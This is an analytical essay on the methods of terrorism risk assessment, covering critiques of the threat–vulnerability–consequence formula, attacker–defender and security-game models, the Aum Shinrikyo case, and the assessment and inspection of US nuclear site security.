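In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. Suppose a depot holds cash on half of all days. On those days a gang always attacks, but the guards always stop it, so the threat is 1 and the vulnerability is 0. On the other days there are no guards and the gang doesn't attack, so the threat is 0 and the vulnerability is 1. Both factors average 0.5, and multiplying these averages gives 0.25, which suggests a successful robbery every four days. But the product is 0 on each day, because the gang never succeeds.

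The general rule is

average of (T × V) = (average T) × (average V) + covariance of T and V

where T is threat, V is vulnerability, and the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together. At the depot it is −0.25, which cancels the 0.25. If the gang instead learns the guards' schedule and comes only when they are away, both averages are still 0.5, but the covariance is +0.25 and the gang succeeds on half of all days. So the formula tends to overstate the risk when defenders put their guards where the threat is greatest, and to understate it when attackers look for weak spots.

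The error can also reverse a ranking. A second depot where threat and vulnerability are both 0.4 every day has a risk of 0.16. Using averages ranks it below the first depot, which scores 0.25, even though the first depot never loses any money in the original version.

Defenders of the formula reasonably reply that this calculation uses the wrong vulnerability. Under the RAND definition, vulnerability is the chance that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs. In the original version the gang attacks only when the guards are present, so that chance is 0 and the formula correctly gives 0.5 × 0 = 0. The National Research Council accepted that analysts could, in principle, estimate conditional probabilities that allow for such links and still multiply them. The objection therefore applies mostly to how people estimate the formula's inputs. If intelligence analysts estimate the threat and site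 inspectors estimate the vulnerability, it may be that nobody checks whether the two numbers describe the same days.

The chance that an attack succeeds depends on how the attacker decides when to strike. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. If that chance is 0.2 on nine days out of ten and 0.8 on the tenth, an attacker who picks a day at random succeeds 26 percent of the time, while one who waits for the best day succeeds 80 percent of the time. Inspectors could not learn which figure to use by studying the site alone.

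Even the correct conditional probability may be no help in choosing a defence. Brown and Cox invented records of two types of attack, by elite and ordinary attackers:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks are easier for both groups. Type A attacks look four times as likely to succeed in the last row only because the elite attackers nearly always used them. A defender who sees only that row will defend against type A, and if the new defences push attackers towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

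The example leaves unclear why the elite attackers preferred type A when type B worked more often. Presumably type A did more damage, in which case the number of successes is not enough to decide which to defend against. The main point still holds, because the 46 percent measures past vulnerability well but is a poor guide to what would happen after defences changed.

### What the attacker can find out

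Brown and Cox's best example involves two possible attacks, say on two port cities. Attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and both sides know these probabilities. A successful attack on an unguarded city would kill 1 million people. The defender can guard one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the defence, which cuts them to 200,000 in either city. The attacker can carry out only one attack and picks the one more likely to succeed.

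With no further information, the attacker picks B. Guarding B alone saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, and splitting the defence saves an expected 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the defender should guard B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker carries out B. With probability 0.4 the answer is no, and the attacker tries A instead. Guarding B alone still saves 540,000 lives, because it does nothing when the attacker switches. Splitting the defence now saves

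0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

so the defender should split it. The defender's estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 were correct in both cases. The best decision changed because of what the attacker could learn.

The research matters only if it could change which target the attacker chooses. If it could only revise B's chance to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, the attacker would choose B in every case, and guarding B would still be right.

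This is a strong argument against giving each attack a fixed probability, but a weaker one against PRA in general. An event tree with a branch for what the attacker learns would also produce the 576,000. Brown and Cox say that analysts can model the attacker's future information, for example with decision trees, and they object to analysts who skip that step and write down a probability. Ezell and colleagues' conditional probabilities could handle the example if the experts knew what research was possible, but the problem is harder when they do not.

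Brown and Cox also drew a mistaken lesson from the example. They wrote that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks, because it will give up if neither would work. This does lower the probability of an attack from 1 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. But every attack that goes ahead then succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack is also 0.72, which is the same as when the attacker can research only B and higher than the 0.6 when it can research nothing.

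### Estimates that change the attack

In the two-city example, the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. If it does, the estimates can affect what happens. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who reads the list. The attacker carries out the third, avoiding the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may be too hard. The ranking is self-defeating because placing an attack in the top two ensures that it won't happen.

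A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who doesn't know which attack would work might trust the defender's experts and try the one they rank as most likely to succeed. The experts will then seem to have predicted the attack, but the attacker would have followed their list even if they had ordered it at random. The same ranking could therefore be self-defeating or self-fulfilling, depending on how the attacker uses it.

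Governments can limit the problem by keeping such rankings secret, but an attacker who can see the new barriers can work out much of the list. The examples also assume that attackers follow simple rules, and they do not show how often real attackers respond this way.

Critics and defenders of the formula also disagreed about whether experts can forecast attacks. Ezell had pointed to a US military project that aimed to predict political crises with 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox replied by quoting an evaluation of the project, which found that crude models could nearly meet the target by relying on what had happened in the previous period. Such a model does well because most countries stay at peace or at war from one period to the next, but it misses every new outbreak, which is the kind of event that matters in forecasting an unprecedented attack.

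### Robust decisions

Brown and Cox's remedy is to stop looking for the one correct set of attack probabilities. The defender should list all the sets consistent with what it knows, which they call an uncertainty set, and make a robust decision. They define this as the choice whose worst expected loss, across the whole set, is smallest. They did not work out the answer for the two cities, but it is easy to do. The table gives expected deaths, and assumes in the last column that the attacker prefers A when both attacks would work:

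| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Learns whether B will work | Learns whether each will work | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Guard B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Split the defence | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The robust decision is to split the defence, which never has a terrible outcome. However, if the attacker can learn nothing, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B.

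A defender who has some idea of the attacker's abilities may do better than the robust rule. If only the first two columns are possible, splitting leads to fewer expected deaths when the chance that the attacker can research B is above 62.5 percent. A defender who is confident that the chance is 10 percent should guard B, and the robust rule would be too cautious. The rule is most attractive when the defender cannot say whether the chance is 10 percent or 90 percent.

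The RAND researchers had recommended something similar in 2005, when they combined several estimates to avoid bad errors. The formula's supporters and critics therefore both favor hedging, although their exchanges suggest less agreement. The RAND method hedges across several estimates of the threat, while Brown and Cox's hedges against what the attacker might know.

### The worst attack for a given budget

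Scoring each site separately in power grids and other networks also misses attacks that do harm only in combination, such as cutting both of two parallel lines. Cox recommended optimisation models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence. The National Research Council also urged DHS to adopt such models quickly. It noted that students at Brown's institution, the Naval Postgraduate School, had used them in more than 100 studies of real networks.

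A small invented network shows how an attacker–defender model works. A northern town needs 50 megawatts (MW) of electricity and has one power line. A southern town needs 120 MW and has two lines, either of which can carry all of it. The attack budget is the number of lines the attacker can cut.

With a budget of one, there are three possible attacks. For each, the model calculates how the operator would reroute the power and how much demand would go unmet. The worst attack is cutting the northern line, which leaves 50 MW of demand unmet. Cutting either southern line leaves none unmet, because the operator uses the other one.

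An attacker who can cut two lines has three possible pairs to choose from. Cutting the northern line and either southern line loses 50 MW, while cutting both southern lines loses 120 MW. The worst attack therefore leaves out the northern line, which was the only critical one when a single line was cut. A planner cannot find the worst pair by starting with the worst single cut and adding a second, because the worst pair may consist entirely of lines that looked unimportant alone. A scoring method that considered one line at a time would give both southern lines a consequence of zero.

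Now suppose the defender can afford to bury one line, which makes it impossible to cut.

| Line buried | Worst loss with one cut (MW) | Worst loss with two cuts (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 120 |
| Northern | 0 | 120 |
| One southern | 50 | 50 |

The defender should bury the northern line if the attacker can cut only one line, and a southern line if the attacker can cut two. To minimise the average loss from an attack, the defender should bury a southern line if the chance that the attacker can cut two is above 50/120, or about 42 percent.

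Analysts can check every attack on a three-line network by hand, but a network with 1,000 lines has about 166 million ways to cut three of them, so they use optimisation software to avoid trying them all.

The model leaves out the chance that the attack fails. An attacker might have a 90 percent chance of cutting one line but only a 5 percent chance of cutting two at once, and the basic model treats both attacks as certain to succeed. It also assumes that the attacker wants to cause the largest possible blackout, but a real group might prefer to black out the northern town because its enemies live there. The model leaves out ordinary failures too. If storms bring down each line once every few years, the northern town will lose power each time its line falls, while the southern town will usually have a spare. A planner who prepares only for two cuts would still bury a southern line. Like other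 worst-case methods, the model cannot show whether burying any line is worth the money.

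## Attackers who do not choose rationally: Aum Shinrikyo and experiments with human players

An attacker–defender model assumes that the attacker wants to do the most damage and can work out how. Real attackers may be deluded, careless or confused. Such irrationality is a bigger problem for deterrence, and for models in which the attacker maximises something, than for PRA. It is mostly wrong to conclude, as people often do, that PRA cannot handle these attackers because nobody can put a probability on what a madman will do.

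### Kinds of irrationality

Some of the confusion arises because people use "irrational" to mean several different things. In game theory, attackers are rational if their choices consistently serve their aims, however horrible the aims are. A sect that wants to end the world may pursue that aim sensibly, and an analyst who knows the aim can predict a good deal of what the sect will do. An attacker with false beliefs, such as one who thinks a harmless liquid is a deadly poison, will choose badly, but anyone who knows the beliefs can still predict the choices. DHS's 2008 rebuttal relied on how seldom anyone knows an attacker's beliefs. Indifference to punishment isn't necessarily irrational, since someone who expects to go to heaven has little reason to fear prison. In the strict sense, only inconsistent choices are irrational, such as dropping a promising plan on a whim.

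The most inconsistent attacker would pick targets and weapons at random, and an analyst could treat this attacker like a storm. In the example with two vaccines, if a terrorist tosses a coin to choose between agents A and B, the experts' 50/50 estimate is correct. It remains correct after the government buys a vaccine, because the stockpile doesn't affect the coin toss. The analyst still needs to know how often such attackers appear, but the same problem arises in PRA for any rare natural disaster.

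Vulnerability analysis also remains fairly useful when attackers do not choose rationally, because whether a door withstands a bomb does not depend on the bomber's state of mind. The worst case in Brown and colleagues' model is still an upper limit on the damage when the attacker blunders, although it may depend on a plan that no real attacker would think of. Irrationality weakens deterrence the most, because the threat of prison works only on people who take it into account.

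### Aum Shinrikyo

Few real groups choose anything like randomly. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had extreme aims and false beliefs, and some of its choices were erratic, but it also learned from its failures. Much of what outsiders know about its decisions comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with several of the sect's former leaders, some of them on death row.

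The sect grew out of a yoga school that Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened in the 1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first taught that he and his followers could prevent the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of February 1990, in which the sect ran 25 candidates at a cost of about $7 million. Asahara had decided beforehand that a defeat would be a sign from God to go ahead with destruction, and he got 1,783 of about 500,000 votes.

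He chose weapons without much analysis. While planning the murder of a lawyer in 1989, he had asked his lieutenants what the most powerful poison was, and one said botulinum. After the election, he ordered them to get it. They sprayed large amounts of what they made from trucks near parliament, the imperial palace, an airport and two US naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. The sect also bought land in Australia to look for uranium, and several members visited an archive in Serbia to read about machines for causing earthquakes.

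An attempt with anthrax in 1993 also failed, but nerve agents worked better. In June 1994, members sprayed sarin at the homes of three judges in Matsumoto who were ruling on a case against the sect. The judges survived, but the attack killed eight people and injured hundreds, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. The subway attack killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospital.

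Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the failure to secrecy. The leaders gave the work to trusted insiders, whether or not they had the right training. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses, but the programme used bacteria. He kept his position through repeated failures because he ranked high in the sect, largely for his religious standing and fundraising. The most skilled chemist had little authority. When an attack failed, some members blamed the sprayer and others the agent, and they could hardly ask an outside expert to settle the question.

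This record only partly supports models in which attackers maximise damage. Such models would predict that Aum would first seek the most powerful poison, as it did. But the sect could not make that poison work and killed people by other means. A ranking based on the assumption that every attacker uses the deadliest agent would not have predicted those means. The attack at Matsumoto was also aimed at three particular people.

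Asahara eventually concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the US government deliberately misled them, and the belief was probably false. But it required thinking about why defenders publish what they do, which would be odd for a madman. Brown and Cox's hypothetical attacker, who reads the experts' list before choosing, reasons in much the same way.

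### Punishment and police pressure

Danzig and colleagues found no sign that the risk of punishment affected the sect's commitment to these weapons. But the police repeatedly disrupted its work, often without meaning to. When they arrested three leaders in 1990 for fraud over a land purchase, the sect thought a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. When officers later asked about a foul smell, members stopped spraying and took the equipment apart. Fearing another raid, members attacked the subway before they were ready, with hastily made, impure sarin.

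Police pressure may therefore still cause a group to hide, delay and make mistakes, even if the threat of prison does not deter it. The pressure can also lead the group to attack sooner, as it did in Tokyo, though Danzig and colleagues think a fully prepared attack would have been far deadlier.

The police had plenty of reasons to investigate Aum more closely. After the lawyer disappeared with his wife and baby son, someone found an Aum badge in their home. In 1993, neighbours of an Aum building complained about the smell and about a jelly-like substance falling from the air. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The police also did not connect the Matsumoto attack to the sect in time, even though the intended victims were judges in the sect's case.

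### What each method would have found in 1994

A PRA in early 1994 would probably have been reassuring. Schmid (1997), in *Terrorism and the use of weapons of mass destruction*, noted that attacks by non-state groups had usually killed fewer than a hundred people, and that anyone who expected the future to resemble the past would have had little to fear. Consulting experts would not have changed the estimate much, because before Aum most of them assumed that terrorists would avoid chemical and biological weapons, since bombs worked and the alternatives were risky (*Weapons of Mass Impact*).

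One surprising attack does not prove that a low probability was wrong. The subway attack's death toll fits Schmid's pattern, but this was partly luck. Danzig and colleagues found that the sect had destroyed a purer supply of sarin a few months earlier because it feared discovery. An analyst who looked only at the death toll would miss that the attack could have killed more people.

Others may have inferred too much from these events. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists responded to the events of that period by predicting a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared followed. The Aum Shinrikyo case can lead analysts to raise or lower their estimates. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure of a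 rich and determined group as evidence that biological attacks are harder than many people had alleged. Danzig and colleagues stressed the sect's persistence and compared living with such groups to Russian roulette, although the odds in Russian roulette are known, unlike the likelihood of an attack.

An analyst who studied Aum could have done better than one who studied terrorists in general. By July 1994, someone who had connected the murders, the complaints and the Matsumoto attack would have put a high probability on another attack. But even an analyst with good intelligence about the sect could have misjudged it. Danzig and colleagues point out that an observer who knew only about the hunt for uranium would have thought the group bizarre and basically harmless, while one who knew only about the chemical programme would have thought it formidable. These two observers would have given very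 different probabilities of an attack.

A vulnerability analysis would not have required any opinion of Asahara's mind. It would have assumed that someone releases a nerve agent on a crowded underground train and examined the consequences. Officials could have used the results to plan evacuations and train hospital staff. The vulnerability existed before the attack, since the trains were just as crowded and enclosed in 1994, although *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, an article written soon after the attack, treated the attack as revealing it.

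They would have needed to make many other plans as well, because the same method would have produced alarming results for botulinum at the airport and anthrax in a residential district, both of which Aum attempted without harming anyone. The method would have given them no reason to prepare for the subway attack first. It would also have directed their attention to trains and hospitals, when the cheapest useful step in 1994 was probably to test the samples the police already had.

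### Guards, gates and imperfect attackers

Aum is a single case, and nobody can rerun it with different defences. Researchers have instead studied inconsistent choices in the laboratory, using security games. In these games, a defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a random patrol schedule. The attacker knows how likely each target is to be guarded, but not where the guards will be that day, and chooses one target. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) lists three systems in real use that assumed a perfectly rational attacker: ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS.

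Such an attacker works out the expected value of each target,

U = x·P + (1 − x)·R

where x is the probability that a guard is there, R is the reward for getting in and P is the penalty (a negative number) for getting caught. The attacker then picks the target with the highest U. If two targets tie, the standard solution assumes that the attacker picks the one the defender would prefer.

The quantal response model allows for mistakes. People choose better options more often, but not always, and they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. The probability that the attacker chooses target i is

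qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) / (e^(λU₁) + e^(λU₂) + … + e^(λUₙ))

The number λ measures how rational the attacker is. At λ = 0, the attacker is equally likely to choose any target, like the random attacker. As λ grows, the attacker approaches perfect rationality. The probability of each choice is therefore an output of the analysis, as the National Research Council wanted.

An invented example with two gates and one guard shows why mistakes matter. At either gate, the attacker gains 1 point by getting in and loses 1 if caught. The defender loses 10 points if the attacker gets in at gate A but only 2 at gate B. The table gives the defender's expected loss.

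| Share of time the guard is at A | Perfectly rational attacker | Quantal attacker, λ = 2 | Attacker tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 83% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Against a perfectly rational attacker, the guard should be at A just over half the time. B is then slightly better for the attacker, who always goes there and finds it open about half the time. But the gates are almost equally attractive, so a real person might easily choose A, where the expected loss is 5. In this game, an attacker who makes mistakes can do more harm than a rational one. This could not happen in Brown and colleagues' model, where the attacker tries to maximize the same damage that the defender tries to minimize. *Beyond Best Response* (2026), which applies these models to deception in computer security, argues that near-ties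 are a basic feature of the perfectly rational solution and that only errors about the tied targets matter much.

The 75 percent row comes from a robust method called MATCH, which limits what any mistake by the attacker can cost the defender. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed this rule:

defender's extra loss ≤ β × attacker's loss from the mistake

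They set β to 1. With the guard at A 75 percent of the time, an attacker who wrongly chooses A gives up 1 point, and the defender's expected loss rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the most the rule allows. A very large β gives the solution for a perfectly rational attacker. Setting β to 0 gives the 83 percent row, where the defender's expected loss is the same whatever the attacker does. This is a robust decision in Brown and Cox's sense.

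MATCH does not need an estimate of λ. In this example, this makes little difference, because a defender who knew that λ was 2 would put the guard at A about 76 percent of the time.

### The experiments

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH and the quantal method on 363 people, who played 8,823 games online. Each player saw eight gates and three guards, with the rewards, penalties and probability of a guard at each gate, and had unlimited time to choose a gate. Players received $1.50 for taking part, plus or minus 15 cents for each point they won or lost in a small sample of their games. The researchers used 104 sets of rewards and penalties, most of them chosen to include both cases where the two methods place the guards differently and cases where they nearly agree. MATCH did as well as the quantal method or better in over 90 percent of the 104 sets.

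This was a surprising win for a method that makes no attempt to describe how people choose. A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, reported that the trouble lay in one part of the quantal model. They kept the formula for mistakes but replaced expected value with a simple weighted sum:

−9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

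They estimated the weights from 33 players. By these weights, an extra 10 percentage points of guarding deterred players about as much as a 2.7-point cut in the reward (0.985 / 0.37), whatever the size of the reward. A player who calculated expected value would care more about the guards when more was at stake. In a statistical test on 100 sets of payoffs, the original model's predictions fitted the players' choices for 8 of them, and the revised model's fitted for 51.

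The new experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games. In the main comparison, the revised method did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of the 22 sets of payoffs and worse in 1. Nguyen and colleagues called this an emphatic answer in favour of modelling the attacker. But when they gave MATCH the same weighted sum and tuned β, the revised method did better in only 5 sets and worse in 3. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing what deters attackers, which a robust method can use too.

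### Volunteers and mass-casualty attackers

Nguyen and colleagues also tested current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit as stand-ins for real adversaries. These players were more rational than the online workers, but the revised method still beat a schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker, though its advantage over MATCH was smaller. This is evidence that training does not make people perfectly rational, but intelligence officers playing a game differ greatly from a sect preparing for the apocalypse.

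The experiments are most convincing as evidence that attackers make small mistakes. Players had every relevant number in front of them and still did not reliably choose the best gate, so a defence that fails when an attacker chooses slightly wrong is a bad idea. Players were also influenced by things unrelated to security. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019), which reused data from the experiments, mentions a target's position on the screen as one possible influence.

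The experiments are less informative about large mistakes. To catch people who were clicking arbitrarily, both teams included two games with an obviously best gate and threw out the results of anyone who missed it. This is sensible in an online experiment, but it also removes the players who most resemble a seriously irrational attacker, such as a sect that might well pass up an unguarded target because of a prophecy.

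The researchers also set the value of each gate. An analyst studying Aum would have had to guess how much Asahara valued killing a judge compared with killing subway passengers, and the sect itself often did not know whether its weapons worked. The players chose alone and within minutes, while Aum's choices came out of years of obedience and rivalry among its leaders, so a value of λ from one setting may mean little in the other. *Beyond Best Response* acknowledges that it takes its values of λ from human-subject studies of physical security, though it is about computer networks.

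Finally, every player had to attack something. They could not give up because there were too many guards, or choose to do something else. The experiments can therefore help a defender estimate where an attack would come, but not how often anyone would attempt one.

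## Securing US nuclear weapons sites against an assumed attacker

The US government describes an attacker, and each nuclear weapons site has to show that it could defeat that attacker. This planning doesn't require an estimate of how often anyone will attack. Vulnerability analysis is most developed at these sites, and it still involves a good deal of probability.

### The design basis threat

The design basis threat is the official description of the assumed attacker. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, it covers the attackers' characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics. The real details are secret, but an invented example might be six people with rifles, explosives and a truck, helped by one employee.

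The NRC defines the assumed attacker for civil sites. Power plants must be able to stop sabotage that would release radiation, and the two civil plants licensed to process large amounts of highly enriched uranium must also be able to stop theft. The Department of Energy (DOE) defines the assumed attacker for the weapons sites, and its semi-autonomous agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), is responsible for securing them.

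The assumed number of attackers, like the attack budget in an attacker–defender model, is partly a judgement about likelihood, and probably also about what a site can afford. It matters a great deal because the rest of the analysis tests only whether the site can defeat the attacker described.

### Assessing a site

Analysts first identify the targets. At a weapons site the target might be a single vault. At a reactor it is usually a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The analysts then list the routes an attacker could take to each target. For every barrier on a route, they estimate how long it would hold and how likely the sensors are to raise an alarm.

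Suppose attackers must cross a fence, break through a door and open a vault, and guards arrive 5 minutes after an alarm. If an alarm sounds at a barrier, it sounds when the attackers start on that barrier.

| Barrier | Time to get through | Chance of an alarm | Time left for the guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 1 minute | 0.8 | 8 minutes |
| Door | 3 minutes | 0.5 | 7 minutes |
| Vault | 4 minutes | 0.99 | 4 minutes |

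The guards arrive in time only if the alarm at the fence or the door sounds. If the two alarms are independent, the probability of this, called the probability of interruption, is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The excellent alarm on the vault does not raise this probability, because the attackers will have finished before anyone responds to it. A stronger vault that took 6 minutes to open would make that alarm useful and raise the probability to 0.999.

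Guards who arrive in time still have to win. The chance that they do is the probability of neutralisation, and the standard formula multiplies the two:

effectiveness = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

If the second probability is 0.8, the defence works 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. The site's vulnerability to this attack is the remaining 28%.

Now suppose an attacker can also get in over the roof, where the probability of interruption is only 0.6. The defence there works 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time. An attacker who knows about both routes will use the roof, so 48% is the figure that matters, and a better fence would waste money until the roof is better protected. This reasoning resembles that of attacker–defender models, except that the attack can fail.

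Staff can measure some of these numbers fairly well. They can climb the fence a hundred times and count the alarms, or time the guards as they run to the vault. The probability of neutralisation is much harder to measure because staff can't stage a real gunfight. The closest substitute is a mock attack, which the NRC calls a force-on-force exercise.

In the 2025 version, inspectors walked around the site and tried out attacks on a model of it. With advice from US special operations forces, they then designed attacks aimed at possible weak points. A mock attack force carried these out with simulated weapons and explosives against one group of guards, while another group continued to protect the site. The NRC ran 33 exercises that year and judged the defence effective in 30, ineffective in two and marginal in one. "Marginal" means that the guards lost part of the target set but not all of it.

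This is decent evidence about the industry but weak evidence about any one site, which normally had two exercises every three years. A site whose defence works 72% of the time would win both exercises 52% of the time (0.72 × 0.72).

### Conditional risk

The full formula for risk is

risk = P(attack) × (1 − effectiveness) × consequence

Risk is again threat × vulnerability × consequence. Analysts who cannot estimate the threat set it to 1, which gives a conditional risk, the expected damage if someone attacks. If a successful theft would do $100 billion of damage, the conditional risk on the first route is 0.28 × $100 billion = $28 billion per attack. The expected loss per year still depends on the unknown chance of an attack. It would be $28 million if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, and $28,000 if it were 1 in a million.

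Setting the probability of an attack to 1 therefore doesn't mean that anyone expects one. The method still uses probabilities for how the alarms perform and how the gunfight ends. It omits only the probability that someone attacks, so it is closer to PRA than a reader would guess from the names. The National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, described the design basis threat as DOE's "current risk-based approach".

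Leaving out the likelihood of attack matters less for choices within one site than for comparisons between sites, as with the infrastructure scoring tools that set the likelihood to 1. It could still matter within a site if attackers can see one improvement and not the other, because the visible one may also deter them. A site with twice the conditional risk of another deserves more attention if attackers are equally likely to try either, or if they seek out the site where they can do the most harm. If they attack the site nearest their homes, the ranking could be wrong.

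### The 2011 study

Congress wanted to know whether PRA could do better, so it had NNSA ask the National Academies. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) is the short public version of a report that is exempt from release. The committee considered its findings too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can read its recommendations but little of the evidence for them.

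The committee advised against using PRA to design security for the weapons sites "at this time", mainly because there is no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies a creative attacker might use or their probabilities. An engineer can list the ways a valve fails and look up how often each one happens, but no such list exists for attackers, who try to invent new methods.

This is a good argument against a PRA of the whole threat, but it also counts against the existing method. The committee said at one point that the missing probabilities were those of an attack's success, which a site assessment is meant to calculate. The 72% in the example applies to a route that somebody thought of. If the attackers find another route, the fence tests and timed runs are little help in estimating their chances.

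The committee still recommended some of PRA's tools, including a structured analysis of how the parts of a security system depend on one another, which it called a "total systems approach". It noted that such an analysis is a common first step in assessing the risks of any complex technology. DOE would in effect do the early stages of a PRA and stop before calculating the final number. The council gave similar advice on bioterrorism in 2008.

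The committee also criticised DOE's existing approach for emphasising some defences over others and paying too little attention to how they interact, which could leave hidden weaknesses. Suppose the fence and door alarms at the invented site both report to one control room, which is out of action a tenth of the time. The probability of interruption then falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the defence works 65% of the time instead of 72%. More sensors would barely help, and an attacker who could disable the control room would face no alarms.

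Organisations outside NNSA are responsible for part of the preparation and response, and they did not appear to work well together. One committee member dissented to stress that a single body should have both responsibility and authority for the whole system.

The committee also thought the attack scenarios were too narrow. It wanted sites to consider a wider range of attackers' aims, abilities and tactics, and to be more creative in devising scenarios. It also recommended that they keep track of what an attacker could find out about the sites. These are sensible ways to find attack routes that nobody has listed, but there is no test for whether the list is long enough.

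DOE's annual cost of securing these facilities rose 69 percent, from $550 million in 2002 to about $930 million in 2010, according to a National Academy of Sciences press notice reproduced in Science Codex's *Risk-based approaches to security at DOE nuclear weapons facilities*. The committee said that costs had risen at unsustainable rates after the September 11 attacks until recently, and that the added security had made the sites' main work much more burdensome.

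### How much to spend

DOE could not determine from either method whether $930 million was too much. Suppose an improvement costs $14 million a year and raises a site's effectiveness from 72% to 86%. If a successful theft would do $100 billion of damage, the improvement reduces the expected damage from an attack by 0.14 × $100 billion = $14 billion. It is worth its cost if the yearly chance of an attack on that site is above $14 million / $14 billion, or 1 in 1,000. The site assessment provides everything else in this calculation, but no way to determine whether the real chance is above or below 1 in 1,000.

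A PRA would provide a figure for that chance, but the committee objected that the figure would have no sound basis. Estimates of the chance that terrorists will obtain a nuclear weapon from anywhere differ widely, and an estimate for one site would be even harder to defend. The committee added that no risk method can determine how much to spend on the security programme, because the government has to decide how much risk to accept, partly on nontechnical grounds. Even officials who agreed on every probability could disagree about how much to spend to avoid a very small chance of a catastrophe.

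The design basis threat determines much of the security budget, because each site has to buy enough security to defeat the attacker it describes. Adding two people to the description may mean more guards at every site, so the officials who write it are making a large spending decision.

### Reactor safety and reactor security

At civil reactors, engineers use PRA to study accidents, while the design basis threat governs protection against sabotage. The NRC keeps the two fairly separate. When it narrowed the work of its outside committee on reactor safety in November 2026, it said in its notice that the committee's reviews do not cover threat assessment, physical security or mock attacks, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

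Accident probabilities don't apply to sabotage, because a saboteur can destroy two pumps that would rarely fail together by chance. But the same combinations of failures lead to a meltdown in both cases, so security staff can use an accident analysis to find out what to protect while ignoring its probabilities.

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules written with advanced reactors in mind. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), PRA mostly complements other requirements under the older rules, but under Part 53 it is central to several tasks, including security planning.

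### Changes to the mock attacks

Larger changes followed an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. The order directed the NRC to revise its security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The next month, the NRC cut its routine security inspections to the minimum number of checks its procedures required.

In April 2026, the commissioners replaced eight of the eleven security inspection procedures with two new ones. They also decided, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), to end the agency's mock attacks after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. Each plant will then conduct its own exercise while the NRC watches. The agency will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective.

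Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Groom argued that plant staff know their buildings better than the NRC does, so their involvement will make the mock attacks more realistic, and that the NRC will still choose the target. Groom also thought people would learn more from an exercise if they worried less about who won.

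Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, makes the fullest criticism in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). He writes that 27 of the 57 plants the NRC had tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. He says that performance has since improved significantly, with 5 to 10 percent of plants failing each year. In 2005 Congress made the exercises a legal requirement and told the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest. Lyman doubts that exercises run by the plants will comply with that law. Gardner's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* quotes the NRC as saying that moving from pass-or-fail exercises to training greatly reduces such conflicts.

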